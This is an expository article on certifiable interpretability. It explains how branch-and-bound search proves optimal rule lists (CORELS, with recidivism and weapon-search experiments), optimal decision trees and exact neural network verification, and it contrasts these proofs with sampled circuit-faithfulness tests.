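# Certifiable interpretability: what optimal rule learning and exact neural network verification can prove

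## What it takes to certify a claim about a model

Interpretability studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Most of its findings are estimates. A researcher proposes an explanation of some behaviour, tests it on a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, and reports how often it held up. Two neighbouring fields use proofs instead. Optimal rule learning looks for the best small, readable model of a dataset and proves that no other model of that kind does better. Exact neural network verification proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a region.

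Optimal rule learning and exact neural network verification both produce a certificate, a record of a computation from which the claim follows without relying on random sampling. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys both fields as problems of finding the best choice among discrete alternatives. Researchers have recently applied the same tools to explanations themselves, which takes some care because most explanations are at first too vague to prove.

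### The models and the claims

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice in verified networks is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off. Exact proofs about networks depend on the fact that once we know which neurons are on, the rest of the network's arithmetic is linear.

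A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules ending in a default, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three rules that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, yes for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, yes for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no for everybody else. A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. Any rule list can be rewritten as a decision tree, and vice versa.

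A proof could settle several kinds of claim that people make about such models. One is that a simple model is as accurate as any of its kind. If a court has proof that a rule list is the most accurate possible and still finds it too inaccurate, it knows that it needs a different kind of model.

Another claim is that certain features of an input are enough to determine the model's prediction for that input. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of features that, when fixed at their current values, guarantee the prediction. The full set of features always qualifies, so researchers look for sets that stop being sufficient if any feature is removed.

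Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, make two more kinds of claim. The first is that a circuit, a subset of the network's components, is responsible for a behaviour. They test this by patching, which means replacing the activations (the numbers that components pass on) outside the circuit with other values and checking whether the circuit alone keeps the behaviour. Faithfulness measures how closely the result matches the full network. The second, more ambitious claim is that a particular algorithm explains a network's accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to output the largest of four numbers. They found that the models gave more weight to larger numbers and copied the numbers they weighted,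 and they used this account to prove a lower bound on the models' accuracy.

The last kind of claim is that a small rule imitates a large model well enough to replace it. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that shrink a collection of decision trees without changing its answer on any possible input. One can require the same exact agreement from a rule that replaces a network.

### A circuit that passes every test

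Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 4, and four neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x − 2) − 8·ReLU(x − 2.5) + 4·ReLU(x − 3)

Suppose a researcher suspects that the first neuron alone produces the network's output. The proposed circuit keeps that neuron and sets the other three to zero, so on this range it outputs x. The researcher tries 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and both the network and the circuit return each input unchanged. At 2.5, however, the network outputs 4.5 and the circuit 2.5, and the two disagree everywhere strictly between 2 and 3. A finer grid would have caught this bump but would still miss a narrow enough one, and a network with hundreds of inputs has far too many points to test.

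When x is restricted to the range from 0 to 2, x − 2, x − 2.5 and x − 3 are never positive, so the three removed neurons already output zero and patching them with zeros changes nothing. This argument covers infinitely many inputs. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that a verifier has to prove that no counterexample can exist, not just report that it found none.

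Real circuits also fail on inputs between those tested. Hadad, Katz and Bassan found in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that image-classifier circuits chosen by sampling kept their agreement with the model throughout a small region around the inputs in only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

Averages also hide failures on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit handles sentences in which one person gives another an object and the model must name the recipient. The paper paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 sources of patch values and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model, a distance between their predicted probabilities that is zero when they match. The mean over the million pairs was 5.15 and the worst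 case was 14.64. Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit matter mainly when the gift is romantic. The pairing was harsher than in the original work on the circuit, because the patch values could come from a sentence about a different place and object, but every prompt came from the task's own templates.

Sampling can still prove statistical claims. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that, with 95 per cent probability, the 96th percentile of the divergences measured on 1,282 independent samples is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This bound leaves one input in twenty uncovered. If the domain is finite and small, testing every input is a proof. The models that Gross and colleagues studied take four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 16,777,216 possible inputs, and a computer can run them all.

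### Statement, domain and replacement

Whether the one-neuron circuit above is "faithful" depends on the exact statement being checked, the input domain, and the values that replace the three neurons outside the circuit. With those neurons set to zero, it is true that the circuit and the network differ by at most 2 over the full range from 0 to 4, but false that they differ by at most 0.1. Between 0 and 2, they agree exactly. If the outside neurons are instead fixed at the values they take at x = 2.5, they add 2 to every output, and the circuit is wrong by 2 at every point from 0 to 2.

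All five kinds of claim need the same three choices before anyone can prove them. Typical forms are these:

| Claim | Exact statement | Domain | What replaces what |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule list is the best of its kind | No rival has a lower cost, counting errors and length | One training dataset | Any list built from the same candidate conditions may replace it |
| Certain features force a prediction | The prediction stays the same while they stay fixed | A neighbourhood of the input, or all inputs | The other features take any values in the domain |
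| A circuit reproduces a behaviour | Circuit and network outputs differ by at most a set tolerance | A region around chosen inputs | Outside components take stated patch values, or any values from a stated range |
| An account of the mechanism explains the accuracy | Accuracy is at least a stated number | All inputs of the task, with their probabilities | Unexplained parts take the values that hurt accuracy most |
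| A small rule imitates a network | Both give the same answer | All inputs, or a stated region | The rule replaces the whole network |

The term "certified circuit" can describe two different properties, and a circuit could have either one without the other. Hadad and colleagues certify that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the network's for every input in a region. *Certified Circuits* (2026) concerns whether a discovery method still returns the same circuit when someone changes the examples that define the behaviour.

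The domain of a claim is just as easy to overlook. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same for all inputs within a given distance of the original. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), the prediction must stay the same for every input in the feature space that shares those values. A set of features can easily meet the first requirement and fail the second, which is much stricter. For rule lists, the domain is the training data, and Angelino and colleagues acknowledge that performance on new data may differ.

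Replacement causes the most trouble in practice, because there is no neutral way to remove part of a network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices researchers have to make in a circuit experiment, including which values to patch in, whether to cut whole components or single connections, and at which positions in the text to do it. No two of the seven published studies they compared used the same combination of choices. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, scored circuits for a copying task in two ways. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved, rather than only the connections that the discovery method had selected, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

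The choice of patch values can reverse a comparison between two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, built pairs of equally large circuits for a task in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. They counted how often the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well on fresh prompts got the better faithfulness score. This happened in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the patch values were activations from other prompts, and in 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. The test on fresh prompts also used activations from other prompts, which somewhat favours that method, so the figures are better evidence that the choice matters than that this method is right.

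A proof still requires a choice of replacements, but it can cover a whole range of them at once. The proofs by Gross and colleagues do this by assuming the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

### Branch and bound

There are usually too many possibilities to check one by one. The standard method is branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into parts and discards any part that provably cannot change the answer. To do this, it uses a bound, a number that the minimum or maximum of a quantity cannot pass. It also keeps track of the best complete solution found so far, called the incumbent.

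Suppose a lender has records of 100 past loans and wants a rule list that predicts which borrowers will default. Each list gets a penalty of 1 point per wrong prediction and 2 points per rule, which favors short lists. The three possible rules, A, B and C, each predict default for the borrowers they apply to. The four candidate lists are A alone, A then C, B alone, and B then C. Every list ends by predicting repayment for the remaining borrowers.

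The search splits the candidates by their first rule and starts with A. A alone gives 18 wrong predictions, for a cost of 18 + 2 = 20, and becomes the incumbent. A then C gives 9 wrong predictions, for a cost of 9 + 4 = 13, and replaces it.

In the lists that begin with B, rule B applies to 50 of the loans and gets 14 of them wrong. The first rule that applies to a loan determines its prediction, so later rules can't correct those 14 mistakes. Every list that begins with B therefore has an objective value of at least 14 + 2 = 16. This is more than 13, so the search discards both lists without computing their objective values. The optimum is 13, and the certificate consists of the two computed objective values and this bound.

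The same comparison of 16 with 13 would have ruled out every list beginning with B, even if there had been a million of them. A weaker bound of, say, 10 would also have been true, but because 10 is below 13, the search would have had to examine those lists. The proof therefore needs valid bounds, and they must also be tight for it to finish in reasonable time.

### The same search inside a network

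To certify a claim about a network, a verifier searches the possible inputs for a counterexample. Bunel and colleagues use the example of a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. One ReLU neuron receives x₁ + x₂ and the other receives −x₁ − x₂. The network's output y is the negative of the sum of the two neurons' outputs. The claim to prove is that y is always greater than −5.

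We can get a quick bound on y by treating the two neurons separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so each neuron passes on a value between 0 and 4. If both passed on 4, y would be −8. No input does this, because the neurons receive opposite numbers and cannot both be on. Ignoring that connection gives a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the original allows and more, so its optimum bounds the original's. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that relaxations are safe because if the enlarged set of outputs satisfies the claim, the real outputs must satisfy it too. But −8 is below −5, so this relaxation neither proves the claim nor produces a counterexample.

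The next step is to split the square along x₁ + x₂ = 0. Where x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, the second neuron is off and the first passes on at most 4, so y is at least −4. Where x₁ + x₂ is zero or less, the first neuron is off and the second passes on at most 4, so y is again at least −4. Since y stays above −5 in both halves, the claim is proved for every input in the square. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that splitting works because a ReLU known to be on or off is linear, so it no longer adds to the relaxation's error.

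*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A program that computed only the −8 bound would be sound but incomplete, because it would answer "unknown" to a true claim. Splitting on the neurons makes it complete, given enough time, because every ReLU is eventually fixed as on or off and only linear problems remain.

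Rule learning proves that no better candidate exists, and verification proves that no counterexample exists, both by bounding whole regions of possibilities at once. In rule learning a region is a set of lists with the same beginning, and in verification it is a set of inputs for which certain neurons are on or off. The verification question is somewhat easier because it only requires knowing which side of the threshold the minimum lies on, not the exact minimum, so the threshold can serve in place of an incumbent from the start. Both problems are difficult because of the number of regions. Twenty undecided neurons allow up to 1,048,576 combinations of on and off, and a practical verifier must discard nearly all of them without examining them individually.

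## Optimal rule lists

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, appeared to be biased against black people. Nobody outside the company could check how the tool reached its scores. Angelino and colleagues asked whether courts needed a secret model or whether a short list of rules could predict just as well. If one search failed to find such a list, a better search might still have succeeded, so they built CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a branch-and-bound program that finds the best rule list for a dataset and proves that no other list is better.

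### Candidate conditions and the objective

CORELS needs data with only yes-or-no features, such as "aged 18 to 20" or "more than three prior offences". Before the search, a separate step called rule mining generates the conditions that rules may use. Each condition is a single feature or a combination of a few, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". The proof covers only lists made from these conditions.

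A rule captures the data points that meet its condition but no earlier condition, and it predicts the more common outcome among them. The default predicts the more common outcome among the remaining points. Choosing a list therefore only requires choosing the conditions and their order, since these determine the predictions.

For a list d with K rules, CORELS minimises

R(d) = (share of training points that d gets wrong) + λK

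λ is the penalty for each rule in the list except the default. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule must correct more than 1 per cent of all predictions to be worth adding.

### The tree of prefixes

A prefix is the ordered sequence of conditions at the start of a rule list. The possible prefixes form a tree with the empty prefix at its root, and each branch adds one condition that the prefix does not yet contain. With 122 candidate conditions, the root has 122 children, and each of those has 121 children.

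CORELS keeps a queue of the prefixes it still has to extend. At first the queue holds only the empty prefix, whose list predicts the more common outcome for everybody. This list can serve as the first incumbent, or the user can supply a better one from a faster, approximate method.

CORELS then repeatedly takes a prefix from the queue, adds each unused condition in turn, and computes a lower bound for every new prefix. If the bound is at least as high as the incumbent's objective, CORELS discards that prefix and everything below it in the tree. Otherwise it scores the list made of the new prefix and a default, updates the incumbent if this list is better, and puts the prefix in the queue if its extensions could still beat the incumbent. Each bound takes little computation because CORELS stores the parent's bound and only has to add λ and the new rule's errors.

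The search ends when the queue is empty. By then, CORELS has either scored each possible list or discarded it because it starts with a prefix that could not lead to anything better. The completed search therefore certifies that the best list found is optimal. The order in which CORELS takes prefixes from the queue affects the running time but not the optimal value.

### How the bounds work

Suppose a dataset has 20 points, λ is 0.05, and the incumbent's objective is 0.20. Each wrong prediction and each rule then adds 0.05 to the objective.

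Prefix A has two rules and makes two errors. As in the lender example, later rules cannot correct these errors, and every list that starts with A has at least two rules. The objective value of any such list is therefore at least 2 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.20. These lists can tie with the incumbent but not beat it, and one optimal list is enough, so CORELS discards A. This lower bound is called the prefix bound, and the other bounds build on it.

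Prefix B has one rule and makes two errors, which gives a bound of 0.15. The list made of B and a default might beat the incumbent, so CORELS scores it. Any longer list that starts with B has at least one more rule, so its objective is at least 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. CORELS can therefore discard all of B's extensions without evaluating them. Angelino and colleagues call this one-step lookahead.

Prefix C has one rule and makes one error. Its bound is 0.10, or 0.15 with lookahead, so neither bound is high enough to discard it. But suppose C leaves five points uncaptured that meet the same candidate conditions, and three have the outcome yes and two have the outcome no. A later rule that captures one of these points captures all five, so they all get the same prediction, whether from a rule or from the default, and at least two of the predictions will be wrong. These two unavoidable errors raise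 the bound to 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, so CORELS discards C and all its extensions.

Under the minimum-support bound, every rule in an optimal list must classify at least a share λ of the data correctly. In the COMPAS experiment, with 6,217 training records and λ = 0.005, that means at least 32 people. To prove the bound, suppose we delete a rule from an optimal list. The points it captured pass to later rules or to the default. In the worst case, every point it classified correctly is now misclassified, but the penalty for length falls by λ. If those points made up less than a share λ of the data, deleting the rule would improve the list, which is impossible because the list was already optimal. The bound also implies that each rule must capture at least a share λ of the data, so the mining step can leave out rarer conditions before the search starts.

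The last bound applies to lists that contain the same conditions in a different order. Suppose condition P applies to six points, four with outcome yes and two with outcome no. Condition Q applies to the two no points and to three others, also with outcome no. If P comes first, it predicts yes and makes two errors. If Q comes first, neither rule makes an error. Both orders capture the same nine points and leave the same points for later rules, so any continuation adds the same number of errors and rules to both lists. The order with fewer errors is therefore always at least as good, and CORELS can drop the other.

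CORELS applies this bound with a lookup table, the symmetry-aware map, which stores the best order found so far for each set of conditions. When the program finds a better order, it replaces the old one and deletes everything below the old one in the tree. For lists of up to five rules from 100 conditions, this reduces the maximum number of prefixes from about 9.1 billion to 390 million. With ten rules and 1,000 conditions, the reduction is about 360,000-fold.

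### Recidivism and weapon searches

The COMPAS experiment used ProPublica's records of people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Angelino and colleagues kept the 6,907 people with complete records, 46 per cent of whom faced a new charge within two years. From 13 yes-or-no features they mined about 122 conditions. They split the data into ten parts and ran CORELS ten times, each time training on nine parts and testing on the remaining one.

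The optimal lists had three or four rules and predicted 66.5 per cent of the test cases correctly on average. COMPAS, which requires answers to more than 130 questions, was correct in 66.0 per cent, a difference well within the variation between test sets. The accuracy of eight other learning methods, including random forests and support vector machines, did not differ significantly either. CORELS was still about as accurate as COMPAS when it could use only age and prior offences. All ten runs with this restriction produced the same list, which predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three prior offences and for people under 25 with two or three.

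The certificate covers only the training data, so the comparison with COMPAS is an ordinary estimate from test data. The proof also doesn't cover fairness. None of the ten optimal lists used race when it was available as a feature, but both the lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history could account for this, since black defendants in the data were on average younger and had more past crimes (4.4, compared with 2.6 for white defendants).

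In a second set of experiments, the researchers predicted whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped. The larger dataset covers 325,800 stops from 2008 to 2012 in which officers suspected the person had a weapon and frisked or searched them. The police found a weapon in 3.3 per cent of these stops. To balance the two outcomes, the researchers resampled the data, which enlarged each training set to 566,839 rows. They compared the resulting rule lists with a score that Goel and colleagues had proposed in 2016, which adds points for a suspicious object, a suspicious bulge, and sights or sounds of criminal activity.

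The lists identified at least 40 per cent of the weapons on average while selecting well under a quarter of the stops. At its lowest threshold, the point score had to select over 30 per cent of the stops to match the best list, and at higher thresholds it found less than a quarter of the weapons. These figures count only weapons that officers found. On a smaller dataset of 29,595 stops from 2014, compiled by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), logistic regression and two other methods found more weapons than CORELS but also raised more false alarms.

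### What each bound saves

Angelino and colleagues measured the value of each part of CORELS by removing the parts one at a time. The table gives average running times on the recidivism data (122 conditions, λ = 0.005) and the NYCLU data (46 conditions, λ = 0.01). The slowdown in brackets is averaged over the ten runs.

| Part removed | Recidivism, minutes | NYCLU stops, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.1 |
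| Taking the prefix with the lowest bound first | 1.03 (1.1×) | 2.2 (2.0×) |
| Minimum support | 1.5 (1.5×) | 1.2 (1.1×) |
| One-step lookahead | 12.3 (13.3×) | 1.7 (1.6×) |
| Map of best orders | 9.1 (8.4×) | over 73 (over 68×) |
| Identical points | over 130 (over 180×) | 4 (3.8×) |

The most valuable bound differed by dataset. On the recidivism data, no run finished without the identical-points bound, probably because even the best list gets about a third of the cases wrong, which puts the incumbent's objective around 0.35. A short prefix has few errors and a small penalty, so its bound stays far below 0.35 unless it also includes the unavoidable errors still to come. On the NYCLU data, most of the saving came from the map of best orders, and one run without it took more than two days.

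In one run on recidivism data, CORELS evaluated 28 million prefixes in 36 seconds. Checking every prefix of up to five conditions would have taken about nine hours and would not have proved the best list found optimal, because a longer one might have been better. Checking every prefix of up to ten conditions would have taken 21 million years. CART, the standard greedy method for decision trees, dates from 1984. Angelino and colleagues estimate that the same CORELS run would have taken 13.5 days on a computer from that year, which helps to explain why researchers settled for greedy methods.

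### Where the search breaks down

Most of the running time goes into the proof. On the recidivism data, CORELS typically found the optimal list within about a second and spent the rest of the minute ruling out alternatives. How long this takes depends heavily on λ, as the results for the NYCLU data show:

| λ | Total time | Time to find the optimum | Rules in the optimum | Longest prefix evaluated | Largest queue |
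|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.61 s | 0.002 s | 2 | 6 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 70 s | 0.008 s | 3 | 11 | 130,000 |
| 0.0025 | 1,600 s | 56 s | 6 to 10 | 16 to 17 | 2.5 million |

A small λ weakens several bounds. Lookahead adds less to each prefix's lower bound, rules with little support become admissible, and more long lists have to be considered. An optimal list cannot have more than 1/(2λ) rules, because the empty list has an objective of at most 0.5. This limit is 12 rules at λ = 0.04 but 200 at λ = 0.0025, which does not restrict the search when there are only 46 conditions. The lists also differ more from one training set to the next when λ is small.

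The number of candidate conditions is a more fundamental obstacle. With 100 yes-or-no features, 5,050 conditions use one or two of them, and with 1,000 features, 500,500 do. Angelino and colleagues designed CORELS for about 1,000 conditions and lists of up to ten rules. They expect difficulty when many relevant features are strongly correlated, because large parts of the search tree are then hard to exclude. The user must also cut numerical features such as income into ranges, and every cut adds a feature. Extra rows of data are much less of a problem. Vidal and Ferry note that CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of examples but is limited to data with few features.

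The search can run out of memory before it runs out of time, because the tree, the queue and the map all grow as it runs. The researchers stopped the recidivism runs without the identical-points bound when the tree reached 500 million entries and took up about 250 gigabytes. An interrupted run still limits how far the incumbent could be from optimal, because the true optimum cannot lie below the lowest bound among the prefixes left to explore.

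### Methods since CORELS

Before CORELS, Rudin and Ertekin had developed an exact method for rule lists. They wrote the same objective as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and the minimum-support bound comes from their work. But general-purpose solvers were much slower than CORELS. In a survey of related work, *Falling Trees* (2026) still describes CORELS as the only method that fully optimises rule lists with this kind of bounded search. Later researchers have mostly changed the formulation, the guarantee or the type of model.

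In 2021, Yu and colleagues removed the mining step by encoding the problem as logical constraints. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of such constraints. A MaxSAT solver also accepts weighted constraints that it may break, and it finds the assignment that minimizes the total weight of the broken ones. As Vidal and Ferry explain, the encoding uses a row of slots, each of which is empty or holds either one condition or one prediction. A rule is a run of conditions followed by a prediction. The two-feature recidivism list above would fill six slots: "more than three priors", "yes", "under 25", "two or three priors", "yes", and "no" as the default.

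For each data point and slot, one variable indicates whether the point is still unclassified and another whether it has met all the conditions of the current rule. Each misclassified point adds 1 to the objective and each filled slot adds λ, so the optimum is the best trade-off between errors and the total length of the list. CORELS, by contrast, penalizes a rule with one condition as much as a rule with two. The drawback of this formulation is its size. With 6,217 data points and ten slots, it needs 124,340 of these two kinds of variable alone, and each additional point adds more.

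Column generation also avoids listing every rule in advance. Dash and colleagues (2018) and Lawless and colleagues (2023) used it for rule sets, which have no order and predict yes if any of their rules applies. The method begins with a few rules and solves a relaxation that may select fractions of a rule. It then solves a second problem, known as pricing, to find a new rule that would improve the solution. If there is none, the relaxation's optimum is a valid bound for all possible rules, including those the method never generated. However, the bound applies to a substitute for the error count, in which a negative example adds 1 for each selected rule that covers it, so a mistake covered by three rules counts three times.

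Röber and colleagues (2025) applied column generation to weighted combinations of rules. Searching exactly for new rules, a step called pricing, is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly, so they use a fast decision-tree heuristic. This lets the method handle large datasets, but a better rule may exist even when the heuristic finds none. *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification* (2026) keeps exact optimisation but reduces the task to finding a single rule, the one that best balances points covered against points misclassified.

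Running the exact search on a sample also saves time. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, calculate how many randomly chosen records are enough for the best list on the sample to be nearly the best on the full dataset. The number depends on the features, the permitted length of the list and the desired precision, but not on the size of the dataset. By their formula, about 16,000 records are enough for lists of up to four single-feature rules from 175 features. With 95 per cent probability, the objective is at most one and a half times the optimum, provided the optimum is 0.05 or more.

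That guarantee is loose, and because it has a 5 per cent chance of failing, it is not a certificate in the strict sense. In practice the lists were much closer to optimal than the guarantee requires. Pellegrina and Vandin tested eight datasets, the largest with 11 million rows, and limited the lists to between three and eight rules. Their method was up to 100 times faster than running CORELS on all the data.

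*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) adapts the prefix, lookahead and length bounds from rule lists to unordered rule sets. It compares each bound with a fixed threshold instead of the best score found so far, so the search returns every rule set that scores below the threshold.

Other recent methods do not prove optimality. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods based on linear programming become intractable on large datasets. Its algorithm guarantees only that the rules cover a certain fraction of the points that the best rule set could cover. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026), Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train weighted rules by gradient descent, the method used for neural networks, on up to 100,000 rows and 1,776 features. They also describe NeuRules,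 a 2026 system that learns the conditions of a rule list and their order in the same way. Gradient descent gives no bound on how much better another list might be. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez add that when the optimum is computed, greedy methods often turn out to have reached it or come close. In such cases, exact search proves optimality but hardly improves the model.

A certified optimal rule list of limited depth can still score worse than a decision tree built by a simple greedy heuristic. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a method for enumerating near-optimal decision trees, including a version restricted to rule lists. With λ = 0.01 and a maximum depth of five, no rule list came within 10 per cent of the greedy tree's objective on three datasets, Bike, Churn and Covertype.

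## Optimal decision trees

An example dataset describes 40 people by three yes-or-no features, x₁, x₂ and x₃. A person's label is yes if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is yes, which is called XOR (exclusive or). Each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ applies to ten people, and x₃ matches the label for six of those ten.

Greedy methods such as CART choose whichever split looks best on its own. Splitting on x₁ leaves ten yes labels and ten no labels on each side, which is no improvement, and the same is true of x₂. Splitting on x₃ reduces the errors from 20 to 16, so the greedy tree starts there. A second split on x₁ or x₂ doesn't help, because it still leaves groups with a six-to-four mix of labels. With a depth of two, meaning at most two splits per person, the greedy tree gets 16 people wrong, while a tree that splits on x₁ and then x₂ gets everyone right.

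### Two sides, two separate problems

To find the second tree reliably, a method has to compare whole trees, and there are far more trees than rule lists. For 20 yes-or-no features, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, count 9.2 million rule lists of up to three rules and 941 million trees of depth up to three. Their program, OSDT, minimises almost the same objective as CORELS, with leaves in place of rules:

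R(T) = (errors of tree T) / N + λ × (number of leaves of T)

N is the number of data points. A leaf is an end point of the tree, where it makes a prediction.

The search is manageable because, once a tree splits the data, the best subtree for one side does not depend on the subtree chosen for the other. If each side has 1,000 possible subtrees, a joint search would compare a million pairs, but two separate searches examine only 2,000 subtrees. A rule list cannot be divided this way, because all the points that a rule does not capture pass to the next rule together.

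Let S be a set of data points, e(S) the number of errors if they all get the more common label, and V(S, d) the lowest cost of any tree for S with depth at most d. Then V(S, 0) = e(S)/N + λ, and for larger d

V(S, d) = min { e(S)/N + λ, min over features f of [V(S_yes, d − 1) + V(S_no, d − 1)] }

S_yes and S_no are the points in S for which the answer to f is yes and no, respectively. The first term is the objective value of stopping at a leaf, and the second is that of the best split. Dynamic programming solves each subproblem once, stores the solution and reuses it whenever the subproblem recurs. The set of answers leading to a node determines its subproblem, regardless of the order of the questions. With 20 features and a depth of three, there are only 9,921 such sets, and all 941 million trees can be built from their subproblems.

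### The integer program and its weak relaxation

In the 2017 work that drew wide attention to optimal trees, Bertsimas and Dunn wrote the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and gave it to a general-purpose solver instead of using this recursion. *RS-ORT* (Heredia Galleguillos, Chumpitaz-Flores and Hua, 2025) uses the same kind of formulation for regression trees, which predict numbers instead of classes.

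All features are first scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each node m has yes-or-no variables that select its feature and a threshold b_m. For each data point i and each leaf t, a further variable z_it is 1 if the point ends up in that leaf and 0 otherwise. If the path to leaf t turns right at node m, the program includes the constraint

(point i's value of the feature chosen at m) ≥ b_m − (1 − z_it)

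When z_it is 1, the point's value must reach the threshold. When z_it is 0, the right-hand side is at most 0, so every point satisfies the constraint.

To compute a lower bound, the solver allows fractions where the original problem requires whole numbers. In a tree of depth two, it can then put a quarter of every point in each of the four leaves. The constraint for right turns becomes "value ≥ b_m − 0.75", which holds for every point if the threshold is 0.5. The constraints for left turns have similar slack, as do those that tie a point's prediction to the value of its leaf. The relaxation can therefore fit any dataset with no error.

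The bound of zero improves only as the solver fixes variables, and a tree with eight leaves already needs 8,000 z variables for a thousand points. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) identifies these per-point variables as one limit on such models. Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025) find in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* that integer programming, SAT and constraint solvers all have trouble beyond a few thousand rows and a depth of three.

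Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues avoid part of the problem by branching only on the variables that describe the tree. To compute a lower bound, they allow a different tree for each data point, which splits the calculation into small independent pieces. They report certifying a regression tree on a dataset of two million rows within four hours, with optimality gaps below 0.1.

### Bounding a subtree

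OSDT uses branch and bound instead of a general solver. It grows trees by splitting leaves and marks some leaves as final. The prefix bound for rule lists carries over to these partial trees. Every tree grown from one with H leaves has an objective of at least

(errors in the final leaves) / N + λH

The recursion gives a similar bound for a single subproblem:

V(S, d) ≥ min { e(S)/N + λ, 2λ }

Either S stays a leaf, or it splits and has at least two leaves to pay for.

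These few lines are enough to certify the XOR tree. Let λ be 0.02. The tree that splits on x₁ and then x₂ has four leaves and no errors, so its objective is 0.08, and it becomes the incumbent. In any tree that splits on x₃ first, each side contains 20 people. A side left as a leaf makes eight errors and adds 8/40 + 0.02 = 0.22 to the objective. A side that splits again has at least two leaves and adds at least 0.04. The two sides together therefore add up to at least 0.08, so no tree that starts with x₃ has a lower objective than the incumbent. The same argument applies to trees that start with x₁ or x₂, and a tree with no splits has an objective of 0.52. The incumbent is therefore optimal among trees of every depth.

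Solving one side of a split also gives a bound for the other side. If the incumbent for S has an objective value of 0.10 and the left side of a new split has a value of 0.06, the right side must have a value below 0.04 for the split to be an improvement. The search can drop the split as soon as the lower bound for the right side reaches 0.04.

Two more of OSDT's bounds depend on λ. Under the first, every split in an optimal tree must receive at least a fraction 2λ of the data, because the minimum-support bound for rule lists also holds for leaves. Each leaf must therefore receive at least a fraction λ, and every split has at least two leaves below it. With 1,000 records and λ = 0.01, each split must receive at least 20 records.

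Under the other bound, an optimal tree can contain a split that reduces the error by λ or less only if at least one of the new leaves splits again. The first split in the XOR tree is an example, since it corrects no errors by itself. A greedy method that requires an immediate gain would reject it.

### Storing solved subproblems

Programs differ in how they identify repeated subproblems. DL8.5 (Aglin, Nijssen and Schaus, 2020) labels each subproblem with the conditions on the path to it, so "x₁ yes, x₂ no" is a single entry whichever question came first. GOSDT, developed from OSDT in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), labels each with the set of data points that satisfy the conditions.

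Suppose that in a set of loan applications, everyone who owns a house also has a savings account. The conditions "owns a house" and "owns a house and has a savings account" then select the same people. DL8.5 stores these as two subproblems and GOSDT as one. This often happens when a program replaces a numerical feature with many yes-or-no questions, such as "income above 30,000" and "income above 30,100". After a few splits, there may be nobody left with an income between the two thresholds, so both questions divide the remaining applicants in the same way.

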